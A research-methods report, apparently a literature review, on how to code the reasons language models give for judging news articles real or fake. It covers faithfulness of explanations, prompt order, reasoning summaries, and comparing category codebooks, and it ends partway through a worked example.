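# Classifying the reasons language models give for fake-news verdicts

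## Verdicts, explanations and the four kinds of signal

Fake-news detection means deciding whether a news article or claim is real or fake. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text, now do this alongside older kinds of software. The model's answer, real or fake, is its *verdict*. A model can also give an *explanation*, which is any text, of any length, that it offers as grounds for the verdict. Most explanations contain several *stated reasons*, each a single ground such as "the quoted institute does not exist". Researchers sort these reasons into categories, count them, and often treat the counts as a description of what the model relied on.

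A small example shows what goes into the categories. Both the article and the explanation are invented. The article runs:

> SHOCKING: your tap water is stealing your sleep! Adults who drink from the tap lose three hours of sleep a night, according to a study that the Nordic Institute for Sleep Hydrology released on 29 February 2023. The institute followed 4,000 people in Norway, a country of 25 million, for a year.

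A model returns the verdict "fake", with this explanation:

> The headline uses sensational language. The Nordic Institute for Sleep Hydrology does not appear to exist. There was no 29 February in 2023. Norway has fewer than 6 million people, not 25 million.

The complaint about the headline is a *style* signal, which covers tone, phrasing and everything else about how the article reads, apart from its claims. The missing institute is a *source* signal, which concerns where the information comes from: cited organisations, references, media outlets and links. The impossible date is a *timeline* signal, which covers dates, the order of events, and whether events could have happened at the times given. Norway's population is a *fact* signal, which concerns whether a claim or number about the world is correct.

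These definitions are close to the ones in a prompt that *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) uses to sort a model's reasons, though its list has three more categories. The same labels fit reasons for believing an article, such as "the tone is sober" or "the dates agree". Because the categories overlap (an impossible date is also a false fact), whoever assigns them needs a rule for such cases.

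### Where the four kinds come from

The categories of style, source and fact predate language-model detectors. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) sorted detection methods into those based on knowledge, context and style, with context meaning how a story spreads through a social network. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) divided content-based methods into knowledge-based and style-based. Zhou and Zafarani (2018), in *A Survey of Fake News*, used four headings: the false knowledge an article carries, its writing style, its propagation and the credibility of its source. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) kept the same four in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*. "Knowledge" corresponds to "fact" in this report, which omits propagation because a model that receives only an article's text has no record of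 who shared it.

Chronology came later as a category of its own. Some earlier fact-checking systems used dates to rank evidence, but mostly for single claims. *ChronoFact* (2024) pointed out that checking events one at a time can miss claims that are false only because they put real events in the wrong order. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, give a real example. One story held that the US congressman Adam Schiff described President Trump's call with the Ukrainian president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the White House released the memorandum a day before Schiff described the call. They present their work as the first to study this kind of falsehood across whole articles. Their test set of 30,706 articles includes true stories told in flashback, so a detector cannot succeed by treating every story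 told out of order as false.

These names are less informative when applied to explanations than to detectors. An older style-based detector computed its verdict from features of the writing, so its builders knew that style had produced the answer. A language model receives the whole article at once, so its explanation may call the article "sensational" even if style didn't produce the verdict.

### What a model has to go on

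In text-only judgment, a model can use only the article and what it retains from training. *Many Ways to Be Fake* tested detectors by giving them a title, a text and an instruction to answer 0 or 1. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) also supplied only the article, and asked for a verdict, a credibility score and a one-sentence rationale.

A text-only model has what it needs for most of the tap-water explanation. The capital letters and the exclamation mark are in the text. Checking the date takes only the rule for leap years, and the model has probably seen Norway's population many times in training. It may fail to recognise the institute's name, but it cannot look the institute up.

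That failure of recognition can have a basis inside the model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found patterns in the internal activity of Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, that respond almost only to names the model can recall facts about. It also found patterns that respond to names the model cannot recall facts about, such as "Michael Joordan". When the researchers artificially strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the smaller model declined nearly every question about unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs, and in one example it refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

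So "this institute is unknown" may accurately describe what the model recognizes, but it doesn't establish whether the institute exists. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 titles of real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" pattern still responded to them more often. An institute founded last year, or a small one that few people write about, could easily trigger the same response as an invented one.

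Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, reached a similar result by studying models' answers. They built more than 60,000 plausible names and terms for things that do not exist, and asked models about them. Models that often declined to describe the invented things also tended to decline more often on real ones, which suggests general caution more than an ability to tell the two apart. To decide what counted as nonexistent, Jung and Gonen had to search a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and they kept only names with no match. The lack of a match is still only a proxy for nonexistence, and a text-only model cannot run the search.

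Models also make the opposite error of treating invented things as real. Across the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set, this happened at a rate of 16.2% when the question was whether the thing existed and 33.4% when the question was what it meant. A news article that quotes an institute presupposes that the institute exists, much as the question about meaning does, so text-only models may well fail to flag many invented sources.

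In retrieval-based judgment, a system queries a search engine or document collection and gives the model the results as evidence before it answers, so the model can compare the article with current documents and cite them. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 52.0% accuracy without any evidence and GPT-4o reached 53.2%, while the ClaimCheck system, which uses Qwen3-4B with live web search, reached 76.4%. Models need retrieval most for news. In *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which allowed models to answer "unknown", GPT-4o did so for 4.07% of claims about settled general knowledge and 32.20% of claims about reported events. Newer models will have different figures, but their training data will still end at some date.

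A model that searches the web can still mistake a lack of results for evidence that a story is false. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, describe a real video about a builder who was impaled on a steel rod in a fall. Their evidence-based checker searched the web, found no credible report and concluded that the story was probably fabricated. Luo and colleagues say it overlooked the possibility that the accident happened where there is little reporting in English, that local outlets used other words for it, or that date limits hid the relevant pages. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compared built-in web search, where a model depends on whatever it finds, with a set-up that supplied selected article summaries. It concluded that models need curated context to check political claims reliably,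 "even with reasoning and web search".

The explanation "the institute does not exist" can be based on an unfamiliar name, a search with no results, or a page that exposes the institute as a hoax. All three count as source signals, so readers of a tally need to know which set-up produced the explanations.

### Three questions about one reason

People who read an explanation tend to run three questions together. Is the stated reason true of the article? Is it a good reason for the verdict? Did it determine the verdict? The answers can come apart, as they do for the tap-water article:

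| Stated reason | True of the article? | Good reason for "fake"? | Did it determine the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational headline | Yes | Weak: real news can have one too | The explanation cannot settle it |
| Institute does not exist | Yes, since it is invented | Strong, if someone has checked | The explanation cannot settle it |
| No 29 February in 2023 | Yes | Fairly strong, though it could be a typing error | The explanation cannot settle it |
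| Wrong population for Norway | Yes | Moderate: it is a side detail | The explanation cannot settle it |

Published cases include reasons that are false and reasons that are true but poor. Another real video in the study by Luo and colleagues bore the date 29 February 2024. The content-based checker, which works without web search, called the date nonexistent and judged the video fake. But 2024 was a leap year, so the stated reason was false. Lai read the rationales for 85 *false positives*, real articles that a model had judged fake, all of them entertainment news. In 29 of them, the rationale mainly argued that claims about someone's private life cannot be verified. That is often true of celebrity reporting, but it hardly justifies answering "fake" instead of withholding judgment.

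Checking the article will not show whether a reason determined the verdict, because that depends on how the model reached it. Luo and colleagues write that the mistake about the leap year contributed to the wrong verdict. It may well have, but the model's explanation does not show what it would have answered if the video had carried another date.

Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it names what in fact determined the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out this contrast and warned that many researchers blur it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's definition of a faithful explanation as one that describes how the model decided, which may differ from the correct argument for the task.

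Suppose a model calls every article with "SHOCKING" in its headline fake, and would have called this one fake whatever population the text gave for Norway. An explanation that cites only the population would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how training a separate component on explanations written by people can lead to this. The component learns to produce the kind of text people give as reasons, but nothing ties that text to the decision. Suppose instead that the false belief about 29 February 2024 did drive the verdict on the video. An explanation that cites it would be faithful but implausible, because a calendar shows that the belief is false.

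Faithfulness can be partial, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring it by degree. An explanation might give four reasons, only one of which influenced the verdict. It can also leave out what influenced the verdict.

Asking people to rate explanations measures how plausible the explanations are, not whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system decided. Sorting reasons into categories has the same limit. A human or machine coder who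 marks "sensational headline" as style correctly records what the explanation contains, but that label does not by itself show what produced the verdict.

### Who uses the coded reasons

How much this matters depends on how the explanations are used. Researchers mostly want to diagnose errors. *Many Ways to Be Fake* coded the reasons its best detector gave to find out which signals contributed most to its decisions, and used the result to suggest improvements for future detectors. Diagnosis requires faithful explanations, because if the model did not rely on the details it cited, work on those details may not reduce its errors.

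Platforms that screen posts automatically have reason to audit their detectors. In Lai's test, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 17.5% of real entertainment articles fake, against 7.4% of real hard news. GPT-5.2 had a similar gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had almost none. A platform that used DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2 to rank posts would push legitimate entertainment reporting down the page. The error rates alone reveal this problem, but the coded reasons suggest a possible cause and give people whose posts disappeared something to contest.

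Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers on five continents for *Show Me the Work* and found that they use explanations more modestly, as cues for where to look. Nine mentioned the need to verify what a tool tells them, and three mentioned faithfulness. One American journalist said of a tool that lists its sources, "I would still click through to each of those sources".

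Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right when posts are removed automatically, but it is too strong when a fact-checker reviews the article. If the explanation is "The institute does not exist", it is worth the fact-checker spending a few minutes searching for the institute, even if the model based its verdict on the capital letters in the headline, because the fact-checker will judge the article on the search results.

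## Getting a verdict and its reasons from the model

Suppose a researcher runs the tap-water article through a model twice, asking for the verdict ("real" or "fake") before the explanation in one run and after it in the other. The two explanations might read almost the same, but only the one written before the verdict could have influenced it. Choices like this affect the tally of reasons before coding begins.

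### Before or after the verdict

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have caused it. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish *causal* faithfulness, where the prediction depends on the reasoning text, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where the text accurately describes how the model decided. An explanation written after the verdict can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

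A model that explains its verdict afterwards has to justify an answer it has already given. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set this task bluntly by giving a model a problem and a predicted answer, and telling it to explain why the answer is correct. A model can do this even when the answer is wrong. In another prompt, they ask for reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect. Asking for both would also be a useful check on news verdicts. If a model can argue fluently that the tap-water article is real, its fluent argument for "fake" is weak evidence of what drove the verdict.

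The drawback of putting the explanation first is that it can change the verdict. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step." They scored it by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on real and on fake articles. The sentence raised the score on English news from 0.568 to 0.666 but barely changed the score on Chinese news (0.676 to 0.677). When the prompt also contained four worked examples, adding written reasoning lowered the Chinese score from 0.725 to 0.681. In *FakeGPT*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2023) found that step-by-step prompting of the same model raised accuracy from 0.756 to 0.775 on a set of celebrity stories but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.608 on short political statements.

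Siegel and colleagues also found that models that explain first tend to be more confident in their predictions. A study that needs to detect small shifts in confidence will therefore have fewer borderline cases.

Even when a prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation second, the request for an explanation can still affect the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before it answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to studies in which merely requesting an explanation made predictions worse. The cleanest method is to get the verdict in one message, store it, and request the reasons in a second message.

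Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before any visible output, so a "verdict first" answer puts the verdict first only in the part the researcher sees. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, lists several current models on which nobody can turn reasoning off, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that even the "minimal" setting does not guarantee that a model skips reasoning.

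### Free text, one sentence, keywords or a menu

Free text lets the model give reasons that the researcher never thought of, but someone has to divide it into separate reasons before counting them. The count also depends on the length of the explanation. Siegel and colleagues varied whether models had to be "concise" or "comprehensive", and they treat the choice as a trade-off because a longer explanation is more likely to include both the factors that affected the decision and factors that didn't. An explanation that repeated the whole article would leave nothing out, but it would be useless. Two studies with different length limits can therefore report different numbers of signals per article even if their models decided in the same way.

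A one-sentence rationale, the format Lai used for entertainment news, is easier to code because it usually contains one main reason, but the model has to choose which one. For the tap-water article, it might mention the impossible date and leave out the missing institute, and the tally would then show no source signal. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) uses a prompt that allows two or three sentences of analysis before the prediction.

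Keywords are even easier to count, and a simple program can do it, but they lose the most information. "Institute" could mean that the institute does not exist, which is a source signal, or that the article gives the wrong founding year for it, which is a timeline or fact signal. A coder cannot tell which from the keyword alone.

When the model chooses its reasons from a lettered list, no coder is needed to categorise them. Huang and colleagues built such a list by asking ChatGPT to explain why a number of fake items were fake, summarising the answers by hand, and then asking ChatGPT which reasons overlapped and what was missing. After several rounds they had nine reasons, lettered A to I, plus J for "other". The model could choose more than one.

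The menu's wording limits what the model can report. Option B is a lack of evidence or credible sources and option E is insufficient supporting materials, so a poorly sourced article could reasonably get either letter. There is no option for dates, so an impossible date such as 29 February 2023 would have to go under "conflicting facts" or "other". If the options always come in the same order, nobody can tell whether the model favors a reason or just its place on the list. When Huang and colleagues asked human readers why a story seemed fake, they cut the menu to five named reasons so that hesitation over a long list would not bias the answers.

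A more basic limit is that they showed ChatGPT the menu together with items already labelled fake. In the separate detection test, they told it to answer in one word "without giving any reasons". The letters are therefore ChatGPT's account of why those labelled items are fake, and they do not explain any verdict that ChatGPT reached.

### Explanation, trace or summary

Researchers can classify a model's reasons without asking it to explain its verdict. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Gemini 3 Flash answered only 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues took its reasons from summaries of its reasoning. They had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick the top three categories from each summary. A reason was therefore counted only if the summary included it and the second model ranked it among the top three.

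Providers reveal little about the first selection. Google describes its thought summaries as "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts". According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning, and developers must opt in to get a summary. Some OpenAI models offer a concise summariser and others a detailed one, so a comparison between two models may be partly a comparison between two summarisers. Anthropic also withholds the raw trace. It has a different model write the summary and states that summarisation preserves the "key ideas". On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so reasons considered early may be easier to find and code.

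Summaries can also change while the detector stays the same. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude 4 models through its cloud service, warns that the prompt for the summarising model "is subject to change".

Sometimes the model returns no summary. A Japanese edition of Google's documentation, *Gemini が考えています*, lists simple requests as one cause, because the model may not reason enough to produce a summary. If obvious fakes count as simple, a tally of summaries will underrepresent them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to be OpenAI staff calls missing summaries from the o3 model "known and expected", particularly when a request includes tools. Web search is one such tool, so studies that have o3 retrieve evidence could lose more explanations than text-only studies. Recent Claude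 models hide the summary by default and return an empty field unless the researcher requests it.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mistral's Magistral among the models that return raw reasoning traces instead of summaries. It also lists Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic's guide contradicts this. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, also return the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the trace to end users but suggests that it might help interpretability research.

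Reasoning traces are hard to code because they can include reasons that the model raises and then rejects. For example, a model may write that a headline is sensational, then add that tabloids do this all the time and drop the point. A coder who counts every mention would still record a style signal, so a summary that left the remark out would give a more accurate count in this case. Coding a trace therefore requires an extra label for whether the model kept or rejected each reason.

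The choice of text may matter less than all this suggests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that explanations written for users help other models predict what the explaining model will do, and they drew the same conclusion from reasoning traces. But they measured predictive value across many answers, so an explanation and a trace could both be informative and still give different reasons for the same article. With an open model, a researcher can check this directly by coding the trace, a summary made with a fixed prompt, and a requested explanation for the same verdicts.

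The amount of reasoning also affects both the verdict and the reasons. In the half of their test set that a model had revised in successive rounds, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash detected 55.22% of articles with small factual distortions at its minimal reasoning setting and 66.02% at medium. Raising GPT-5.1's setting from none to medium increased its detection rate on the same articles from 48.50% to 51.68%, but lowered its rate on stories written from only a topic from 73.45% to 67.43%. All the articles in the test set are fake, so these figures cannot show whether Gemini became better at telling fake articles from real ones or just more likely to answer "fake".

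### Naming reasons in the prompt

The same doubt applies to prompts that tell the model what to look for. Huang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 missed too many fake items, so they added their nine reasons, with descriptions, to the prompt. They tested the new prompt on samples with equal numbers of real and fake items. On articles from a collection hosted by the data-sharing site Kaggle, accuracy in the two-way task rose from 0.577 to 0.774. Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve conditions, but fell from 0.644 to 0.630 on political statements accompanied by background on the speaker.

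They suggest that the list may have taught the model what fake news looks like, or may have nudged it towards answering "fake". The nudge alone could raise accuracy a lot without any new understanding. In an invented example, a model that catches 30 of 100 fake articles and clears 90 of 100 real ones has an accuracy of 60%. If it then required less evidence to answer "fake", and so caught 70 fakes and cleared 80 real articles, its accuracy would rise to 75%, although it would be weighing the same evidence as before. If only 50 articles in 1,000 were fake, the same change would *lower* accuracy from 87% to 79.5%, because the extra false positives would outnumber the extra fakes caught.

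Another of their results is consistent with the nudge. When the model could also answer "unclear", the list made it less likely to give that answer for fake items in most datasets, and more likely for real items in over half of them. The authors acknowledge that they are not certain why the prompt works.

Hu and colleagues tried to restrict GPT-3.5 to one kind of reason by telling it to think "from the perspective of" either common sense or textual description, which covers roughly what this report calls style. On English news, the common-sense version scored a macro F1 of 0.698 and the textual version 0.611, while open-ended step-by-step reasoning scored 0.666. On Chinese news, the common-sense and textual versions were nearly equal, at 0.678 and 0.667. The English articles came from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, where a breathless tone may be a poor sign that a story is false.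 Hu and colleagues left out a version restricted to factual accuracy because they expected the model to invent facts, so the experiment does not compare style with fact.

The effect sizes in both studies are out of date, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Newer papers use similar designs but don't repeat the experiments. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) includes a prompt with a codebook of criteria, among them source credibility, and *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* includes one that restricts the model to logic and common sense. Anyone who wants to use a list of reasons with a current model should compare it with a plain prompt on the same articles.

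Prompts can also name reasons by accident. The codebook prompt defines fake news partly by its sensationalism and lack of credible sources, so a model that cites sensationalism may be repeating its instructions. Even the 0-or-1 prompt in *Many Ways to Be Fake* tells the model to use "logic, known facts, and misinformation patterns", which could increase the number of fact signals in the summaries.

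A gain from such a prompt shows that the model's verdicts score better under that prompt than under the plain one. It does not show that the model was already using reasons like those listed, or support the explanations it gives under the plain prompt, which could all be wrong without changing either score. If anything, the change in verdicts after an instruction to use common sense suggests that the model had been doing something different without it.

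The gain also does not show that explanations under the new prompt give the model's real reasons. A model told to judge by textual description will write about tone, but it may still answer "fake" because it recognises the story as a known hoax. To test this, a researcher has to keep the prompt fixed and change the article.

### A prompt template and the settings to record

The following template is for text-only judgment with free-text reasons:

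> Decide whether the news article below is real or fake. Call it fake if any claim that matters to the story is false. Use only the article and what you already know.
>
> Answer in this order:
>
> Verdict: real, fake or unclear.
>
> Reasons: up to four, one per line, each in a single sentence. Give fewer if you have fewer.
>
> Article: [title and full text]

The prompt doesn't name any category of reason, and it works for both "real" and "fake" verdicts. It defines "fake" because some articles mix true and false claims, and without a definition, a model that finds one wrong figure could justify either verdict. Each reason goes on its own line so that the coder doesn't have to split sentences. The request is for reasons rather than a transcript of the model's thinking because Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

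Offering "unclear" as an answer is optional, but without it a model has to call a story real or fake even when it cannot verify the story. When Huang and colleagues allowed the answer on the Kaggle articles, with their original prompt, accuracy on the articles the model decided was 0.708, compared with 0.577 when it had to choose real or fake. Accuracy fell to 0.572 when every "unclear" was counted as an error, so a study should report how often the model gave that answer.

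Two prompt variants are worth running on a random sample, one that asks for the verdict alone and one that asks for the reasons first. If verdicts differ more between the variants than between repeats of the same prompt, asking for reasons is changing the verdicts those reasons are supposed to explain.

| Setting | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the runs | Models and their summarisers change |
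| Prompt | Full text, including punctuation | Small changes in wording or spacing can alter verdicts |
| Order of fields | Verdict first, reasons first, or separate messages | Reasons that come first can influence the verdict |
| Temperature | The value, or the provider's default | It controls how much chance enters the choice of words; *FakeGPT* used 1 |
| Reasoning | Effort level, and whether the model can skip reasoning | More reasoning can raise or lower accuracy |
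| Text coded | Explanation, trace or summary, with the summary setting | Each can contain different reasons |
| Missing text | Number of refusals and empty summaries, by verdict | The gaps may not be random |
| Articles per request | One, or the size of the batch | *FakeGPT* sent ten at a time, so one item could affect the answer to the next |
| Tools | None, or the search tool and its settings | Search changes the evidence, and may suppress summaries |
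| Reruns | Number per article, and how the study combines them | A single run can be a fluke |

There is no standard number of reruns, but one is too few. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that the same model can give different outputs and explanations for identical input. Researchers should keep the reasons from every run along with the majority verdict, since five runs can all label the tap-water article fake but give different reasons, some based on the date and others on the institute.

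## Choosing the categories and drawing their boundaries

The same stated reason can fall into different categories in different studies. "The Nordic Institute for Sleep Hydrology does not appear to exist" fits two of the categories that Wang and colleagues used, entities and sources. It would count as a lack of evidence or credible sources on the lettered menu that Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT, and probably as factuality under Hu and colleagues' headings. Srba and colleagues reviewed 175 papers and found no agreed list of credibility signals. To interpret a study's tally of reasons, readers therefore need its *codebook*, the list of categories with definitions and rules for borderline cases.

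### Five lists compared

The prompt that Wang and colleagues used to sort reasoning summaries has eight labels. Timeline, sources, facts and style closely match the main four categories. The others are:

- *Entities*: organisations and people, with their titles and roles
- *Context*: background, quotes, examples and details of the situation
- *Structure*: section headers, templates and dataset fields
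- *None*: no detectable signal

They count seven categories in their main text because they leave out "none" there. Hu and colleagues used a shorter list of textual description, common sense, factuality and others. They took 500 samples from each of two datasets and sorted GPT-3.5's rationales by hand. A rationale could go in several categories.

Two further lists describe articles rather than explanations. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, built SheepDog, a detector trained to disregard writing style. For part of the training, they gave GPT-3.5 fake articles and asked which of four problems each one had. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals*, asked language models a separate question about each article for each of 19 signals, to be answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". Most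 of the signals come from a community group at W3C, the organisation that sets web standards. The first version, *Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision* (2023), had 18 signals. The later list drops "low credibility organisation" and adds "clickbait" and "misleading about content".

The table sorts all five lists by the main four categories. "In part" marks a category that belongs in more than one row.

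| | Wang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Leite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Style; structure | A: emotional bias or misleading intent (in part); D: informal or vague language; H: oversimplification or exaggeration (in part) | Textual description | – | Informal tone; emotional valence; polarising language; sensationalism; clickbait; incorrect spelling; incivility; impoliteness |
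| Source | Sources; entities (in part) | B: lack of evidence or credible sources; E: insufficient supporting materials; G: misinterpretation or misquotation (in part) | – | Lack of credible sources; inconsistencies with reputable sources (in part) | Evidence; document citation; expert citation; source credibility; reported by other sources; explicitly unverified claims |
| Timeline | Timeline | – | – | – | – |
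| Fact | Facts; entities (in part) | C: conflicting facts; G (in part); H (in part) | Factuality | False or misleading information; inconsistencies with reputable sources (in part) | – |
| None of the four | Context; none | A (in part); F: lack of context; I: doctored images or videos; J: other | Common sense; others | Biased opinion | Bias; personal perspective; call to action; inference; misleading about content |

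Only one list has a category for dates, so a study that used any of the others would report no timeline signals, however often the model mentioned them. The list from Leite and colleagues also has no category for false claims, because its purpose is to predict whether an article is false from other features. If a model's reason was that the article gave the wrong population for Norway, that reason would fit no category. Wu and colleagues left out style on purpose. In all these cases, a count of zero would be due to the missing category and would not be evidence about the model.

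Matching categories by name can also mislead. Wang and colleagues use "context" to mean details inside the article, while option F on Huang and colleagues' menu includes comments, retweets and information about users, which are outside it. Structure is in the style row because headers and templates affect how an article reads. But a stray dataset field is evidence of how the text was produced, so researchers studying machine-written news may want to count structure separately.

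### Rules for the hard cases

An invented institute is both an organisation and a source, and it is also a false claim about the world. A workable rule is to code a name by its role in the article. If the article cites the institute as the origin of its information, the reason is a source signal. If the institute only takes part in the story, for example by going bankrupt, the reason is a fact signal. Under the same rule, a made-up expert whom the article quotes is a source signal, and a made-up minister who resigns is a fact signal. A codebook that keeps an "entities" category can reserve it for participants in the story.

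Without such a rule, a study may undercount source signals. Wang and colleagues had a model add invented references to organisations and named professionals to make some of their fake articles more convincing. A coder who follows their definitions could put all these references under entities.

A wrong date could go under timeline or fact. One test is to ask whether changing only the date would remove the complaint. If it would, the reason is a timeline signal. For example, Larry Fine of the comedy trio the Three Stooges wrote in his autobiography that the television executive Fred Friendly had invited them to perform at the first Super Bowl, in January 1967. The fact-checking site Snopes, in *Did The Three Stooges Perform During First Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2020), points out that Friendly had left the network, CBS, in 1966. An earlier date for the game would remove that objection, so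 it belongs under timeline. The objection that the trio never performed belongs under fact, because no change of date would answer it. Sometimes changing either the date or another detail would work, as with "Obama was not president in 2023". The coder can then choose timeline whenever the explanation mentions the time.

The phrase "no evidence" can mean that an article offers no evidence or that none exists. Huang and colleagues print two explanations with similar wording but different codes. One, coded B, cites "a lack of evidence to support the claim" of a state representative. The other, coded E, finds "no evidence to support the claim" that COVID-19 tests contained the virus. Their definition of E covers news that offers some evidence but too little, and neither explanation mentions whether the item offered any.

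"The article cites no study" is a source signal, while "no study has found that tap water affects sleep" is a fact signal. When the wording could mean either, the coder can use a temporary label, and researchers can report the totals twice, once with all these reasons under source and once with all of them under fact. If the main conclusion differs between the two sets of totals, the data do not support it. A complaint that an article cites "no studies, documents or experts" should count once, although the list from Leite and colleagues could count it as three signals: evidence, document citation and expert citation.

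Reasons that call a story implausible deserve their own category. Hu and colleagues put them under common sense. In their example, an official is said to have taken the welfare payments of 509 citizens, owned nine properties and had six wives, and GPT-3.5 called the story outrageous and extremely rare in reality. Huang and colleagues seem to have merged implausibility with factual error. Their questionnaire for human readers offers "contradicts common sense" as a reason, but their results list "Fact Conflict" instead. If these are the same option, the results don't distinguish readers who merely found a story unlikely from those who spotted a mistake.

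Coders can separate *fact* from *plausibility* by reserving the fact label for explanations that state or clearly imply the correct information, such as "Norway has fewer than 6 million people." Any explanation that rests on a sense of what usually happens goes under *plausibility*. The distinction matters because events often make the news for being unlikely, so a model that relies on plausibility may reject true stories that a model with the relevant facts would accept.

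"I cannot verify this" has at least three meanings. It may mean that the article itself describes something as unconfirmed, such as a death that the police have not confirmed. Leite and colleagues have a signal for this, "explicitly unverified claims", and it fits under source. It may also mean that a search found nothing, and then the code depends on what was missing, such as source for an institute or fact for an event. When a text-only model writes it, it usually means only that the model lacks the information to judge the claim. The sentence then reports no signal, so it should get a separate label, *unverified*, that stays out of the totals for the main four categories. An explanation that gives only this reason for a "fake" verdict, as with some of the celebrity stories that Lai examined, contains no signal for that verdict.

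### Direction, specificity and checkability

A category name alone does not show whether the reason counted for "real" or for "fake". This is not a problem for three of the five lists, which include only faults. Huang and colleagues collected reasons why items were fake. Wu and colleagues asked the model about their four problems only for fake articles, and assigned every real article a zero on all four. Leite and colleagues worded all 19 signals so that their presence suggests low credibility. In their earlier list of 18 signals, a "yes" counted towards misinformation for 13 signals and against it for the other five, which included citing experts. A "no" had the opposite effect.

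Wang and colleagues' labels can count for or against an article being real, but the prompt does not record which. All their articles are fake, so every wrong verdict is a "real" verdict. The model probably thought the facts were wrong when "facts" appears beside a correct verdict, and right when it appears beside an incorrect one. A tally that adds or compares these labels as if they meant the same thing combines opposite judgments.

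Coders should mark each reason separately as counting for "real", for "fake" or for neither, since an explanation for a "fake" verdict may concede that some details are accurate. Reasons for "real" may also be less detailed. *From Fragments to Facts* (2025), which generates explanations for Hindi news, found that fact-checkers give little justification for true stories because they treat these stories as self-evident. The researchers had to standardise these explanations so that each one stated that the story was true. Models that learned from such writing may be just as brief.

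The second extra code records whether the reason points to a specific passage. A reader should be able to underline the words it objects to or, if the complaint is that something is missing, the claim that needed it. "There was no 29 February in 2023" passes, and "the article contains inaccuracies" does not. *CANDY* (2025), which tests how well models fact-check Chinese misinformation, has a related category for flawed explanations, "overgeneralized reasoning", which covers speculation from broad or superficial criteria. Vague reasons are hard to test later, because a researcher checking whether a reason affected the verdict needs to know what to edit.

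A specific reason can still be false, and its category does not show that either. *CANDY* has separate labels for reasons a model made up and reasons that contradict real-world facts. Under factuality, Hu and colleagues give the example of a fake story claiming that people in China could now marry at 18. GPT-3.5 judged it real, giving the false reason that Chinese law said so. A coder who checks whether reasons are true should record the result in a separate column.

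Finally, coders can mark whether someone could check the reason from the text alone, with at most arithmetic or a calendar. This helps to identify reasons the model could not have checked. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) let human participants select the features that had influenced them, and one option was double-checking with other news. A text-only model cannot do that, so if it writes "no reputable outlet has reported this", it is relying on memory or guessing. The same problem affects "reported by other sources" on the list from Leite and colleagues, whose models see only the article.

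### One explanation under three codebooks

Wang and colleagues print a shortened version of one of their fake articles, which expands on the story about the Three Stooges. It says the trio performed at halftime of the first Super Bowl on 15 January 1967, alongside two university marching bands. It also cites an archive with the acronym NALEE, which supposedly recognised the performance as a milestone. According to Snopes, the bands did perform but the Three Stooges did not. NALEE is probably invented too, since this article went through the step that adds made-up references.

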